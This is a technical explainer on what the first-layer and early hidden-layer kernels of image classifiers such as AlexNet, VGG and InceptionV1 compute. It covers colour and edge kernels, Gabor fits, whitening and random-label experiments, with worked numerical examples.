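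InceptionV1 is an image classifier that Google researchers published in 2014. Most of its first-layer units also belong to these two groups, but its kernels are messier than those of other networks. People sorted the units by hand, so someone else might group some of them differently.

In *An analysis of information segregation in parallel streams*, Tamura (2024) calculated a colour index, an orientation index and a preferred spatial frequency for every first-layer kernel in 16 versions of AlexNet. Each version had two parallel streams of convolutional layers that join only near the output. Spatial frequency was counted in light-dark cycles across the kernel. One kernel that preferred red had a colour index of 0.994, an orientation index of 0.027 and a preferred frequency of zero. Another, with oblique bands, had a colour index of 0.001, an orientation index of 0.770 and a preferred frequency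 of two cycles.

The colour and orientation indices were negatively correlated in all 16 of these models, with a correlation of -0.57 in one of them. Strongly coloured kernels tended to have weak orientation and coarse patterns, while strongly oriented kernels tended to have little colour and finer patterns. A small fraction scored high on both indices, including a horizontal kernel with yellow on one side and blue on the other. In 12 of the 16 models, the two streams differed significantly in colour index, although both started from random weights.

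Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, counted the colour-selective units in VGG-M, whose first layer has 96 kernels of 7×7 pixels. For each unit, they averaged up to 100 image patches that excited it most, giving more weight to stronger responses. They measured the angle between the main direction of colour variation in this average and the grey axis. By this index, 40% of the first-layer units were colour-selective. Because the index is computed from image patches rather than from the kernel's weights, it also depends on which colours are common in photographs.

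Removing colour from the test images raised VGG-M's error rate from 27.5% to 51.1%. This increase measures how much the whole network, not just its first layer, depends on colour.

Frija-Altarac and Toews found a similar division in the first-layer kernels of two classifiers, VGG16 (3×3 kernels) and the deeper ResNet50 (7×7 kernels). Before training, the kernels had no particular structure. After training, they tended to be either strongly oriented, with similar orientations in all three colour slices, or strongly symmetric and coloured. For two-dimensional kernels, they call a part symmetric only if its weights depend only on distance from the centre. This is stricter than symmetry under reflection, since a kernel for a vertical line is unchanged by reflection through the centre but does not meet their condition.

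Some kernels fit neither group. Tamura excluded 11 of the 128 first-layer kernels in one model because they were flat. The pooled analysis of 16 models includes 1,895 kernels. If each model had 128, about 7% were left out, presumably also because they were flat. Other kernels have patterns too irregular for any simple name.

### Pairs of opposite kernels

Many first-layer kernels are nearly the negative of another kernel in the layer, with light and dark swapped. Shang, Sohn and colleagues (2016) measured this in AlexNet in *Understanding and Improving Convolutional Neural Networks via Concatenated Rectified Linear Units*. They scaled each kernel to unit length and found the kernel in the same layer with the lowest cosine similarity to it. An exact negative would give a value of -1. The first-layer values centred well below zero, whereas kernels made of random numbers gave values only slightly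 below zero. In deeper layers, the trained kernels' values moved gradually toward zero.

The comparison with random kernels is weak because trained first-layer kernels are smooth and random ones are not. The lowest cosine similarity between one random kernel with 363 weights and 95 others is typically about -0.13. If smoothness restricted the kernels to combinations of 20 basic patterns, the lowest similarity would be about -0.5 by chance alone. Smoothness could therefore explain part of the measured opposition.

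Shang and colleagues proposed and tested a specific explanation. A unit with kernel w and no bias outputs max(0, z), where z is the weighted sum of its inputs, and a unit with kernel -w outputs max(0, -z). Subtracting the second output from the first gives z, so the two units together preserve what the ReLU would remove from either one alone. *Towards Understanding the Invertibility of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) uses the same identity to reconstruct a layer's input from its output.

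If this is why the pairs exist, a network that gets both outputs from one kernel should not need them. Shang and colleagues replaced the ReLU with a function that returns both max(0, z) and max(0, -z), and the pairs disappeared. In a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10, they made this change after the first layer only and halved the number of kernels there. The average error fell from 6.90% to 6.45%, so half the kernels were evidently enough when each produced both outputs.

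### Why these weights can be read directly

Fleuret considers it quite reasonable to view filters as images in the first layer, but far less so in later ones. In the first layer, the inputs x_i in the formula for a convolutional layer are the red, green and blue values of the image, so each weight multiplies one colour of one pixel at a known offset. *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* describes the output of a first-layer AlexNet unit, before the ReLU, as the output of a linear filter minus a constant.

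The weights and the bias therefore determine the response to every possible patch, so one can calculate that response without running the network on test images.

The kernel also shows which patch excites the unit most. Let the norm ‖p‖ of a patch p be the square root of the sum of its squared values. For a kernel w, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality states that

w · p ≤ ‖w‖·‖p‖

with equality only if p is a positive multiple of w. Among all patches with the same norm, the one that produces the largest response is thus the kernel itself, apart from its scale. *Local Unsupervised Learning for Image Analysis* (2019) makes the comparison especially simple by multiplying unit-length kernels by unit-length patches. The response is then the cosine of the angle between the two, and it reaches 1 only when they match exactly.

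A kernel with negative weights can be a pattern of differences from average brightness, but not a patch of raw pixels, because brightness is never negative. A network receives these differences if one subtracts the average from its input.

Fixing the norm is only one way to limit the patch. If each pixel can instead take any value from 0 to 255, the strongest response comes from setting a pixel to 255 where its weight is positive and to 0 where it is negative. The best patch then depends only on the signs of the weights, though their sizes still determine how much each pixel contributes to the response.

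Some networks, such as ResNet50, apply batch normalization between the convolution and the ReLU. This shifts each unit's output and multiplies it by a learned factor. A negative factor reverses the kernel's polarity, so one has to include it before interpreting the signs of the kernel's weights.

The argument also applies to networks that begin by cutting the image into non-overlapping patches, such as vision transformers and ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows parts of their design. Their first layer applies linear kernels to these patches, so each weight still multiplies a known pixel and colour. No ReLU directly follows this layer, so the reason Shang and colleagues identified for pairs of opposite kernels in AlexNet does not apply.

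### How closely ideal filters fit

In *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs* (2021), Bertoni, Montobbio and colleagues trained a network on grayscale CIFAR-10 images. To imitate the early visual system, they placed a layer with a single 11×11 kernel in front of a layer with 64 kernels of 7×7 pixels. They fitted Gabor functions to the learned 7×7 kernels and reported a mean correlation of 92.61%.

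Each Gabor function has eight adjustable numbers: its amplitude, two coordinates for its centre, its orientation, two widths, its frequency and its phase. Matching 49 weights this closely with eight numbers is a substantial result. But the mean correlation of 0.926 covers only the 48 kernels with the highest correlations, and some kernels in the layer had more complex shapes. Its square is 0.86, so even among the selected kernels, the fit typically leaves about 14% of the variation unexplained.

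The 7×7 kernels also receive the output of the single 11×11 kernel, after a ReLU and batch normalization, rather than pixels. The 11×11 kernel, which does receive pixels, was round and had a 93.67% correlation with a Laplacian of a Gaussian. When Bertoni and colleagues removed this first layer, the 7×7 kernels became a mixture of oriented shapes and Gaussian-like blobs. *LGN-CNN* (2019), an earlier study of the same design, likewise found Gabor shapes with and without the single-kernel layer, although adding the layer changed how elongated they were.

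A kernel can correlate highly with a derivative kernel without computing a derivative. The usual correlation coefficient, which Bertoni and colleagues used, subtracts each kernel's average weight before comparing the kernels, so it ignores m00, the sum of the weights. The misleading 3×3 kernel from the previous section, whose weights sum to 5, has a correlation of 94.5% with the Sobel kernel even though, unlike Sobel, it responds to uniform brightness.

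### Gabor filters or Gaussian derivatives

The same learned kernel can often pass for either a Gabor filter or a Gaussian derivative. Along the direction in which the weights vary, and ignoring overall scale and sign, the formulas are:

Gabor filter: exp(-x²/(2s²)) · cos(2πfx + φ)

first Gaussian derivative: x · exp(-x²/(2σ²))

second Gaussian derivative: (1 - x²/σ²) · exp(-x²/(2σ²))

A Gaussian derivative measures a rate of change in the smoothed image, whereas a Gabor filter measures how strongly a wave of frequency f is present near a point. Depending on its phase φ, a Gabor filter can be antisymmetric like a first derivative, symmetric like a second derivative, or somewhere in between.

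An antisymmetric Gabor function is a sine wave multiplied by a Gaussian envelope. If the wave's period is long compared with the envelope, the sine is almost a straight line across the kernel, and a straight line through zero multiplied by a Gaussian is proportional to the Gaussian's first derivative. The derivative is therefore a limiting case of the Gabor family, so a good Gabor fit doesn't rule out that a kernel is a first derivative.

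A row of three weights can be both a discrete derivative and a sampled Gabor function. Every antisymmetric kernel of this size is a multiple of [-1, 0, 1], and every symmetric one that sums to zero is a multiple of [1, -2, 1]. A 3×3 kernel has nine weights and a Gabor function has eight adjustable values, so a close fit would be weak evidence for the Gabor description.

Seven weights barely help. The first row below samples a Gabor filter with a period of 6 pixels and an envelope whose standard deviation is 1.5 pixels. The second samples the first derivative of a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1.05 pixels:

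```
Gabor filter           0.00  -0.36  -0.69   0.00   0.69   0.36   0.00
Gaussian derivative   -0.06  -0.36  -0.69   0.00   0.69   0.36   0.06
```

The two ideal filters have a correlation of 99.7%. The kernels that Bertoni and colleagues selected differ from their own best Gabor fits by much more than these two filters differ from each other.

Symmetric kernels offer a clearer test in principle, because the second derivative of a Gaussian sums to zero and a symmetric Gabor filter generally does not. With the same period and envelope as above, the Gabor filter's seven weights sum to about 1.1, compared with a central weight of 1, so it responds to uniform brightness. A correlation coefficient does not show this difference, so one has to add up the weights. Even then, training may have shifted the sum for reasons unrelated to either formula.

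Gaussian derivatives and Gabor filters are easier to tell apart as descriptions of a large kernel with many bands. Each additional order of differentiation adds one band to a Gaussian derivative, so the first derivative has two bands and the second has three. Matching a kernel with four or five bands takes a third or fourth derivative, whereas a Gabor filter only needs a higher frequency or a wider envelope.

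### Opposite signs in different colours

Negative weights beside positive ones in a grayscale kernel compare two places, but when a kernel takes a colour image, opposite signs can also compare two colours at the same place. The table gives the responses of three small kernels, each with a row of three weights per colour. The grey-edge kernel has [-1, 0, 1] for all three colours. The colour kernel has [1, 1, 1] for red, [-1, -1, -1] for green and zeros for blue. The colour-edge kernel has [-1, 0, 1] for red, [1, 0, -1] for green and zeros for blue.

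| Three pixels under the kernel | Grey-edge kernel | Colour kernel | Colour-edge kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey edge: 10, 10, 50 in every colour | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Uniform red: red 50, green and blue 10 | 0 | 120 | 0 |
| Green to red: red 10, 10, 50; green 50, 50, 10; blue 10 | 0 | -40 | 80 |

The colour kernel's weights sum to zero, but it is not a spatial derivative, because it responds to a uniform red patch. A spatial derivative must therefore pass the zero-sum test from the previous section in each colour slice separately. The grey-edge kernel does not respond to the boundary between green and red because the rise in red cancels the fall in green.

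Frija-Altarac and Toews describe each colour slice of a kernel by its first moments, m10 and m01, which form an arrow pointing toward increasing brightness. In the trained first layers of VGG16 and ResNet50, the three arrows usually point in similar directions, which produces a grey edge filter. In a few strong ResNet50 kernels, some arrows point in opposite directions, and the printed kernel shows a gradient between colours such as yellow and blue.

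A unit is opponent when one kind of input excites it and a contrasting kind inhibits it. *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning* (2020) treats spatial opponency and colour opponency as separate properties, in networks modelled partly on the retina. In the versions trained on ImageNet, the vast majority of spatially opponent units were also colour-opponent, so finding one property in a kernel doesn't rule out the other.

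### Kernels with several stripes

AlexNet's large kernels can fit several light and dark stripes. A kernel with several stripes behaves more like a band-pass filter, which responds to a limited range of frequencies, than like a first or second derivative. *Phase Harmonic Correlations and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) notes that first-layer filters usually have a well-localized Fourier transform, meaning that it is concentrated in a small region of frequencies.

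To illustrate the difference, suppose that a row of 11 weights follows a sine wave under a Gaussian envelope with a standard deviation of 2.5 pixels. The sine wave has a period of 5.5 pixels, so two cycles fit across the kernel. The table compares this kernel's strongest responses to input waves with those of [-1, 0, 1]. Each input wave swings 20 grey levels above and below its average.

| Input | [-1, 0, 1] | Striped kernel |
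|---|---|---|
| Ramp rising 10 levels per pixel | 20 | 1 |
| Step of 40 levels | 40 | 36 |
| Wave with a period of 22 pixels | 11 | 4 |
| Wave with a period of 5.5 pixels | 36 | 61 |
| Wave with a period of 3 pixels | 35 | 3 |

The striped kernel barely responds to the ramp, although a ramp has a constant first derivative. It responds well to a step, but most strongly to repeated stripes that match its own spacing. The kernel [-1, 0, 1], by contrast, responds almost equally to stripes 5.5 pixels apart and stripes 3 pixels apart.

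The striped kernel's response to the step also depends on the step's position. Moving the edge two or three pixels to either side changes the response from 36 to -19, which the ReLU sets to zero. A kernel with the opposite signs would output 19 there. The pairs in AlexNet's first layer can therefore detect edges at positions that one kernel would miss, as well as edges of both polarities.

### What a nonzero sum means after normalization

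Most image classifiers do not receive raw pixel values. Shang and colleagues, for instance, subtracted the training set's mean from each colour channel of their ImageNet images and divided by the channel's standard deviation. With mean μ_c and standard deviation s_c for colour c, the unit's response before the ReLU becomes

b + Σ_c Σ_m Σ_n w_c(m, n) · (x_c(m, n) - μ_c)/s_c

Subtracting the mean doesn't change the output of a kernel slice that sums to zero, because the terms with μ_c cancel. A slice with a nonzero sum now compares the patch with the mean of the training images. For example, if the training mean is 100 and the standard deviation is 1, the 3×3 kernel that sums to 5 now returns -100, 0 and 100 on flat patches of brightness 80, 100 and 120. Before normalization, it returned 400, 500 and 600.

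The kernel still mixes brightness with slope, but average brightness no longer adds a large constant to every response. The learned bias can shift the responses further. To interpret such a kernel in terms of the original image, one divides the slice for each channel c by s_c, then subtracts μ_c times the sum of the new weights from the bias.

Dividing by s_c can also give a slight colour preference to a kernel that looks perfectly grey when printed. If the three colours have different standard deviations, equal weights on the normalized input correspond to unequal weights on the original red, green and blue.

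Normalization also changes the effect of zero padding at the image borders. Padding raw pixels with zeros surrounds the image with black, but after mean subtraction the same padding surrounds it with the average colour of the training images. An edge kernel then responds weakly at the border of an image close to that average and strongly at the border of a much brighter or darker one.

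## Training on random labels and freezing random first-layer filters

Kernels that measure edges and colour contrasts appear in the first layer of many trained networks. In *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, Chowers and Weiss (2022) tested whether they appear because recognition requires them. They trained networks on random labels, which left nothing to recognize, and they also froze the first layer at its random starting weights. To compare whole layers instead of single kernels, they first needed a measure of what a set of kernels responds to.

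### The energy profile of a layer

A 3×3 patch of a colour image is a list of 27 numbers. The principal components of a large collection of such patches are 27 perpendicular patterns of unit length, u_1 to u_27. The patches vary most along the first, and each later component accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible. For a layer with K kernels, w_1 to w_K, the energy in component i is the kernels' mean squared projection on it:

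e_i² = (1/K) Σ_k (w_k · u_i)²

The values e_1 to e_27 make up the layer's energy profile. Chowers and Weiss compare two layers by the correlation coefficient between their profiles, so the order of the kernels and their overall scale don't affect the result.

The profile measures sensitivity to spatial frequency because the principal components of photographic patches are approximately waves. Three grayscale pixels in a row are enough to see the pattern. Suppose that each pixel has variance 1, that neighbouring pixels have a correlation of 0.9, and that the two outer pixels have a correlation of 0.81. The principal components are then:

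| Component | Weights | Variance of the patches along it |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.57, 0.59, 0.57 | 2.74 |
| First difference | -0.71, 0, 0.71 | 0.19 |
| Second difference | 0.42, -0.81, 0.42 | 0.07 |

Apart from scale, these are almost exactly [1, 1, 1], [-1, 0, 1] and [1, -2, 1], in order of increasing frequency. The calculation uses only correlations between pixels, so derivative shapes can arise without reference to edges or objects. In larger patches, the later components are finer waves. In colour patches, some components also contrast colours, so a component's place in the profile does not depend on frequency alone.

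Random starting kernels have roughly equal energy in every component. After training, the energy profile peaks at intermediate frequencies and is low at both ends. Chowers and Weiss trained VGG11, an 11-layer relative of VGG16, from different random seeds. The resulting profiles correlated at 0.99 on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA (celebrity photographs), and at 0.97 on CIFAR-100 (small images in 100 classes). When the number of first-layer kernels changed, the profiles correlated at 0.98 on all three datasets. Correlations between VGG11 and ResNet18 were lower, from 0.80 to 0.92.

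The average correlation between trained and starting profiles ranged from -0.18 to -0.04. These values show little except that the starting profile is flat, because its small random fluctuations around a constant do not correlate with anything.

### Random labels and a frozen first layer

The profiles from random labels closely matched those from true labels, with correlations of 0.90 on CIFAR-10, 0.91 on CIFAR-100 and 0.96 on CelebA. They matched even though a network trained on random labels can only memorize its training images, so no particular set of kernels should be best for the task.

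Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) had already suggested a reason in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, which is that a 3×3-pixel patch is nearly independent of the image's label. A small piece of blue sky, for example, could come from an image of a bird, a plane or a ship. True labels therefore give kernels of this size little more information than random labels do.

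Training on random labels can leave a network with useful weights. Maennel and colleagues trained VGG16 on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels and then on 25,000 different images. The second training went faster than from a fresh start, even when they first scaled the weights back to their original size. With a different starting scale and number of random classes, it went more slowly than from a fresh start. They attributed this to the later layers having specialized in the first task.

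In the freezing experiment, Chowers and Weiss trained VGG networks of several depths on CIFAR-10, with the first layer either trained or frozen with random kernels. Freezing made less difference as depth increased, and the deeper networks had almost the same loss and accuracy either way, on both training and validation images. The later layers evidently learned to compensate for the random kernels.

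A deep VGG network does not need edge-shaped kernels in its first layer to classify CIFAR-10 images, so the presence of such kernels is not evidence that the network needs them there. A learned kernel can still be read the same way, because [-1, 0, 1] computes a difference in brightness whatever the training labels were and whether or not the network could have managed without it.

### A formula for a linear network

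If the labels contain so little information about small patches, something else must make the profiles agree. Chowers and Weiss looked for the cause in a much simpler network with one convolutional layer and no ReLU. Its output is the sum of the kernels' responses, each averaged over the whole image. The weights start small and random, and gradient descent with step size η reduces the squared error.

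They assume that the labels are uncorrelated with each principal component of the patches, and that different patches in the same image are uncorrelated with each other. Let λ_i² be the patches' mean squared projection on component i, which is the variance in the table above if the mean patch is zero. After t steps, and with a very large number of patches, the energy profile is

e_i = c · |1 - (1 - ηλ_i²)^t| / λ_i + ξ_i

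Here c combines the constants shared by every component, and ξ_i is a remainder that vanishes as the starting weights approach zero.

The formula arises because gradient descent fits chance correlations between the labels and the patches, which occur in a finite training set even when the two are unrelated. The typical size of these correlations is proportional to λ_i. Fitting one completely requires a weight equal to the correlation divided by the variance λ_i², so the weight is typically proportional to 1/λ_i. Each step removes a fraction ηλ_i² of what remains to be fitted, so after t steps the network has fitted a fraction 1 - (1 - ηλ_i²)^t.

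For the three-pixel example, with η = 0.1, c = 1 and no remainder, the profile develops as follows:

| Steps | Average | First difference | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| 50 | 0.60 | 1.42 | 1.12 |
| 1,000 | 0.60 | 2.29 | 3.79 |

The layer is most sensitive to average brightness at first, to the first difference after 50 steps, and to the second difference after 1,000 steps. The peak at the first difference resembles the intermediate peak in trained networks.

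In the limit of endless training, e_i is proportional to 1/λ_i, so the typical response to component i, e_i times λ_i, is the same for every component. This is called whitening, after white noise, which has equal power at all frequencies and therefore no correlation between one position and another. Whitening thus removes the correlation between neighbouring pixels. Training that stops earlier whitens only the components with large λ_i.

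The derivation has two weak points. Its second assumption doesn't hold for real images, where nearby patches are strongly correlated. The proof also treats the size of each chance correlation as if λ_i determined it exactly. That size is the absolute value of a zero-mean Gaussian variable, which has a standard deviation of about 76% of its mean regardless of the amount of data, so the profile of a single linear network can scatter widely around the formula.

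### Whitening in trained networks

Despite these problems, the formula fits real networks with ReLUs and the usual classification loss. Chowers and Weiss held the learning rate constant and chose the number of steps t that best matched each profile. The correlations were 0.94 on CIFAR-10, 0.96 on CelebA and 0.90 across five ImageNet models, compared with 0.1 for random starting weights. This is a good fit for a formula with one adjustable number, although two curves with a single broad peak can correlate highly and still differ in detail.

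They also measured whitening directly, by correlating first-layer outputs at positions different distances apart. Ten pixels apart, the image's red, green and blue values have a correlation above 0.5. The curve of correlation against distance is almost the same for the outputs of 64 random kernels. After training, the correlation at ten pixels is about 0.2, so trained first layers remove much of the correlation between positions but fall short of perfect whitening, which would make it zero.

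Two further experiments changed the supposed causes one at a time. In the first, they sorted the CIFAR-10 images by their energy in one principal component and divided them into ten equal classes, so that small patches did predict the label. With the 15th component, the correlation between the profiles from these labels and from random labels fell to around zero. Labels can therefore shape the first layer, and ordinary object labels have little effect on its profile because they are almost uncorrelated with small patches. (For each class in CIFAR-10 and in a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the measured correlations were close to zero.)

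The second experiment kept the true labels and multiplied one component of every patch by a constant α, which multiplies the corresponding λ_i² by α². With that change, the formula still matched the trained networks. This is better evidence for the theory than the original fit, because the formula predicted how the profile would change.

### Why whitening does not explain edges

Sets of kernels that look different can have the same energy profile. The profile doesn't change when a set is rotated, meaning that an orthogonal matrix replaces its kernels with weighted combinations of one another. Three unit-length kernels that compute an average, a first difference and a second difference have a flat profile, and so do the kernels [1, 0, 0], [0, 1, 0] and [0, 0, 1], which only copy one pixel each. Matching profiles therefore don't prove that networks trained on random labels learn edge-shaped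 kernels.

The linear network is an extreme case because gradient descent changes all its kernels by the same amount at every step, so kernels that start near zero end up nearly identical. A layer with 64 copies of one kernel can have the same profile as a layer whose 64 kernels have different orientations.

Maennel and colleagues examined kernels from 70 networks trained on random labels, each with 64 first-layer kernels of 5×5 pixels. The leading principal components of the kernels resembled principal components of the image patches or combinations of those components, but they noted that this alignment was not obvious from the individual kernels.

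Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, showed how different whitening kernels can look. Let the rows of a matrix W be the kernels, and let C be the covariance matrix of the patches. The outputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance if

WᵀW = C⁻¹

If W satisfies this equation, so does QW for any rotation Q. Three solutions were compared on 12×12 patches from four photographs of trees, leaves and similar subjects. Whitening by principal components produced waves that extended across the whole patch. Requiring W to be symmetric produced tiny spots with a surround of opposite sign.

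The third solution came from independent component analysis (ICA), which requires the outputs to be statistically independent as well as uncorrelated. Its kernels were localized and mostly oriented, like edge detectors. The conference version, *Edges are the 'Independent Components' of Natural Scenes*, reports 106 oriented kernels among 144, along with 37 small checkerboards and one kernel for average brightness. The kernels from all three solutions whiten the patches, so their energy profiles would be essentially the same.

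The sets differ because correlations between pairs of pixels determine the strength of each wave in an image, but not how the waves line up. An edge forms where waves of many frequencies align. Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), noted that if the alignment is randomized and the wave strengths are kept, the images' principal components look the same as before. A theory based only on pairwise correlations therefore cannot predict edge kernels.

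Their own explanation was sparse coding, which represents each patch I as a sum of patterns φ_i with coefficients a_i, as few of them active as possible. Learning minimizes

Σ_x,y [I(x, y) - Σ_i a_i φ_i(x, y)]² + β Σ_i S(a_i/σ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second uses a function S, such as log(1 + x²), to favour a few large coefficients over many small ones. β sets the strength of this term, and σ scales the coefficients. Olshausen and Field trained 192 patterns on 16×16 patches from photographs of the American northwest. Almost all the patterns became localized, oriented and responsive to a limited range of frequencies. The images had already been whitened and stripped of their highest frequencies, so the sparseness term, not whitening, produced the edge shapes.

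ICA also yields sparse outputs. Bell and Sejnowski measured this by kurtosis, which is zero for a Gaussian distribution and higher for one with a sharp peak and long tails. Kurtosis averaged 10.04 for the ICA kernels, 3.74 for the principal components and 4.5 for the symmetric solution. Researchers disagree about how much this matters for efficient coding. According to Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2009), in *Natural Image Coding in V1*, some earlier studies found that the higher-order correlations ICA can exploit were insignificant, while others reported gains of more than 100% from ICA.

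Sparse coding and ICA produce edge kernels without labels, so the structure of photographs alone can be enough to produce them, but a classifier may acquire its kernels in a different way. *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs* (2025) compares ICA kernels with the first layers of deep networks and tracks the kurtosis of first-layer outputs during training on ImageNet. It proposes ICA as a simplified model of what these networks learn. The proposal is plausible because a classifier with ReLUs can respond to more than pairwise correlations, but similar-looking kernels do not establish a common mechanism.

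### How a network uses random kernels

The kernels [2, 1, 3] and [3, 1, 2] have no negative weights, and neither looks like a derivative. But subtracting the second output from the first gives the output of [-1, 0, 1]. The first layer of VGG11 has 64 kernels with 27 weights each, so if the kernels are random, practically any 3×3 colour kernel is a weighted sum of them.

The ReLU sets negative outputs to zero, but with no bias, about half of the 64 random kernels give a positive output for any one patch, and 32 outputs are usually still enough to determine the patch's 27 values. The next layers can therefore recover information about edges from a frozen random layer. The freezing experiment doesn't show whether the network detects edges in those later layers.

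Gavrikov and Keuper (2023), in *The Power of Linear Combinations*, went further and froze every spatial kernel (those larger than one pixel), while still training the 1×1 convolutions, which only form weighted sums of channels. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by 3 to 8 percentage points in networks that place 1×1 convolutions after the spatial ones. It fell by 35 points in ResNet-18, whose main blocks lack this arrangement. The ability to recombine random kernels evidently explains much of this gap.

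To isolate the effect, they put a 1×1 convolution directly after each spatial layer of a small ResNet, with no ReLU or normalization in between. Each pair of layers is then equivalent to a single convolution whose kernels are weighted sums of the random ones. With 128 times the usual number of random kernels, the frozen network reached 91.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 91.6% for the ordinary trained network. In the first layer, training had combined the random kernels into structured ones. As the number of random kernels grew, the variety of patterns among these combined kernels fell to slightly below that of the ordinary network.

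Smaller networks have given similar results. *Towards Understanding the Invertibility of Convolutional Neural Networks* tested networks of one to three convolutional layers with fixed random kernels on CIFAR-10 and found that their accuracy was not too far below that of networks with learned kernels. On ImageNet, however, *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014) reports that performance fell quickly when the first one or two layers were random and dropped to near chance with three or more. It cautions that different layer sizes or starting weights might do much better.

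Kernel size may be part of the explanation. AlexNet's first layer has 96 kernels of 363 weights each, so if the kernels were random, combining them could not produce every possible kernel. Gavrikov and Keuper found that the benefit of learning kernels increases with their size, and that a smaller kernel in the first layer narrowed the gap between frozen and trained networks.

Image statistics can also provide better starting weights than random numbers. *Pre-Warm* (2026) fills half of a small network's first layer with patterns from the first batch of training images, using raw patches, their principal components or the centres of clusters of similar patches. The most useful kind of pattern depends on the dataset.

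The shape of a fixed kernel matters more when the network has few kernels to combine. *Convolutional Neural Networks Do Work with Pre-Defined Filters* (2024) uses only 16 fixed kernels, repeated throughout the network, and trains the weights that combine their outputs. In that setting, edge kernels outperformed random ones.

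## Kernels in the hidden layers of InceptionV1

Each weight in a network's second layer multiplies a first-layer unit's response at a known position, not the brightness of a pixel. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah calls first-layer weights "contextualized automatically", but a reader can understand a later layer's weights only by first knowing what the units at both ends respond to.

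Olah and other researchers at OpenAI worked this out unit by unit for much of InceptionV1. Most of the examples below come from the network's first five layers, which contain 1,056 units.

### What a hidden slice compares

Suppose a first-layer unit responds to vertical edges where brightness rises to the right. One row of its map is 0, 0, 40, 0, 0, so the only such edge is in the middle. A second-layer unit that applies the slice [-1, 0, 1] to this row gets 40, 0, -40 at the three interior positions. The result is positive where the edge lies to the right, negative where it lies to the left, and zero at the edge itself. Two equally strong edges, one on each side, also give zero.

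The slice is still a finite difference, but it measures a change in edge strength rather than brightness. A positive result means that this kind of edge is stronger on the right than on the left, where it may be absent.

In a network without ReLUs, the slice would measure a derivative of brightness. For example, if the first-layer kernel is also [-1, 0, 1], applying it twice to a row of pixels v gives v(x + 2) - 2v(x) + v(x - 2), a second derivative with a spacing of two pixels. With a ReLU between the layers, the two kernels no longer combine this way.

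Negative weights also play a different role in the hidden layers. A map that has passed through a ReLU has no negative values, so a negative weight can lower the next unit's response but never raise it. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) therefore read a positive weight as excitation by the earlier unit at that position and a negative weight as inhibition. In the first layer, a negative weight raises the response when the pixel is darker than the training average, because the normalized input is then also negative.

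Some units in InceptionV1's fourth layer respond to the absence of colour. Almost all their large weights are negative and apply to channels that respond to particular colours. Each channel's slice of the kernel looks like a blur with its sign flipped. Together, the slices suppress the unit's response to those colours, leaving black, white and grey. Since negative weights alone can't produce a positive response, the bias or some smaller positive weights must supply it.

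One slice is seldom enough to predict a unit's response. A unit in the fourth layer can receive input from all 192 units in the third, with one slice for each, and its response depends on the sum of their contributions and the bias. If the slice on a vertical-edge channel matches an edge perfectly and contributes 40, but the slice on a texture channel contributes -60 and the bias is 10, the sum is -10. The ReLU sets this to zero, so the unit doesn't respond to the edge.

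### Two differences with a ReLU between them

The effect of the ReLU is easiest to see with the smallest derivative kernel, [-1, 1], applied in two successive layers. The table shows the first kernel's output before the ReLU, then the second kernel's output without and with a ReLU between the two kernels.

| Row of pixels | First kernel | Second kernel, no ReLU | Second kernel, with ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
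| Line: 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, -1, 0 | 1, -2, 1 | 1, -1, 0 |
| Rising step: 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1, -1, 0 | 1, -1, 0 |
| Falling step: 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, -1, 0 | 0, -1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

Without the ReLU, the two kernels together act as [1, -2, 1], and the line and the rising step produce different outputs. With the ReLU, the first layer outputs 0, 1, 0, 0 for both, because the ReLU keeps the rise in brightness on the left of the line and discards the fall on its right. No kernel in the second layer can then distinguish the line from the rising step. For the falling step, the first layer outputs all zeros.

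The second kernel therefore does not complete a second derivative, even though each kernel computes a first derivative of its own input.

A second first-layer unit with the kernel [1, -1] can supply what is missing. For the line, its map after the ReLU is 0, 0, 1, 0, which records the fall in brightness. The second layer now has two channels and two slices, and the result depends on the pair:

| Slice on the rise channel | Slice on the fall channel | Response to the line | What the unit computes |
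|---|---|---|---|
| [-1, 1] | [1, -1] | 1, -2, 1 | Second derivative of brightness |
| [-1, 1] | [-1, 1] | 1, 0, -1 | Change in edge strength, whatever the polarity |

The slice on the rise channel is [-1, 1] in both units, but it helps compute a true second derivative of the image in only one of them. So even someone who knows exactly what a channel contains can't interpret its slice without the unit's slices on the other channels.

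According to *Bilinear Decomposition*, no simple formula describes how the inputs of a ReLU layer interact without considering their particular values. The paper proposes replacing such layers with bilinear ones, whose outputs are weighted sums of products of pairs of inputs, so that an output can be traced back to its inputs from the weights alone. The network must be designed with these layers from the start, so the method does not help with InceptionV1.

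### From edges to lines and curves

Researchers refer to the early layers of InceptionV1 by the names in the table.

| Layer | Units | Some of the patterns its units respond to |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | Edges of one polarity, colour contrasts |
| conv2d1 | 64 | Edges of either polarity |
| conv2d2 | 192 | Lines, tiny curves, corners, textures |
| mixed3a | 256 | Early curves, small circles, changes of texture |
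| mixed3b | 480 | Curves, spirals, boundaries between objects |

The kernels of conv2d1 are 1×1, so each slice is a single number that weights a whole first-layer map. Even so, this layer produces an important new kind of unit, the complex Gabor unit, named after the complex cells of the visual cortex. It takes positive weights from several Gabor-like units with similar orientations, including pairs with opposite signs. For an exact pair with equal weights, the sum is

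max(0, z) + max(0, -z) = |z|

where z is the weighted sum that the first kernel computes. The unit therefore responds to an edge regardless of which side is brighter. Le and Kayal built an absolute value into their edge unit by design, and InceptionV1 learned an approximation of it from its training images.

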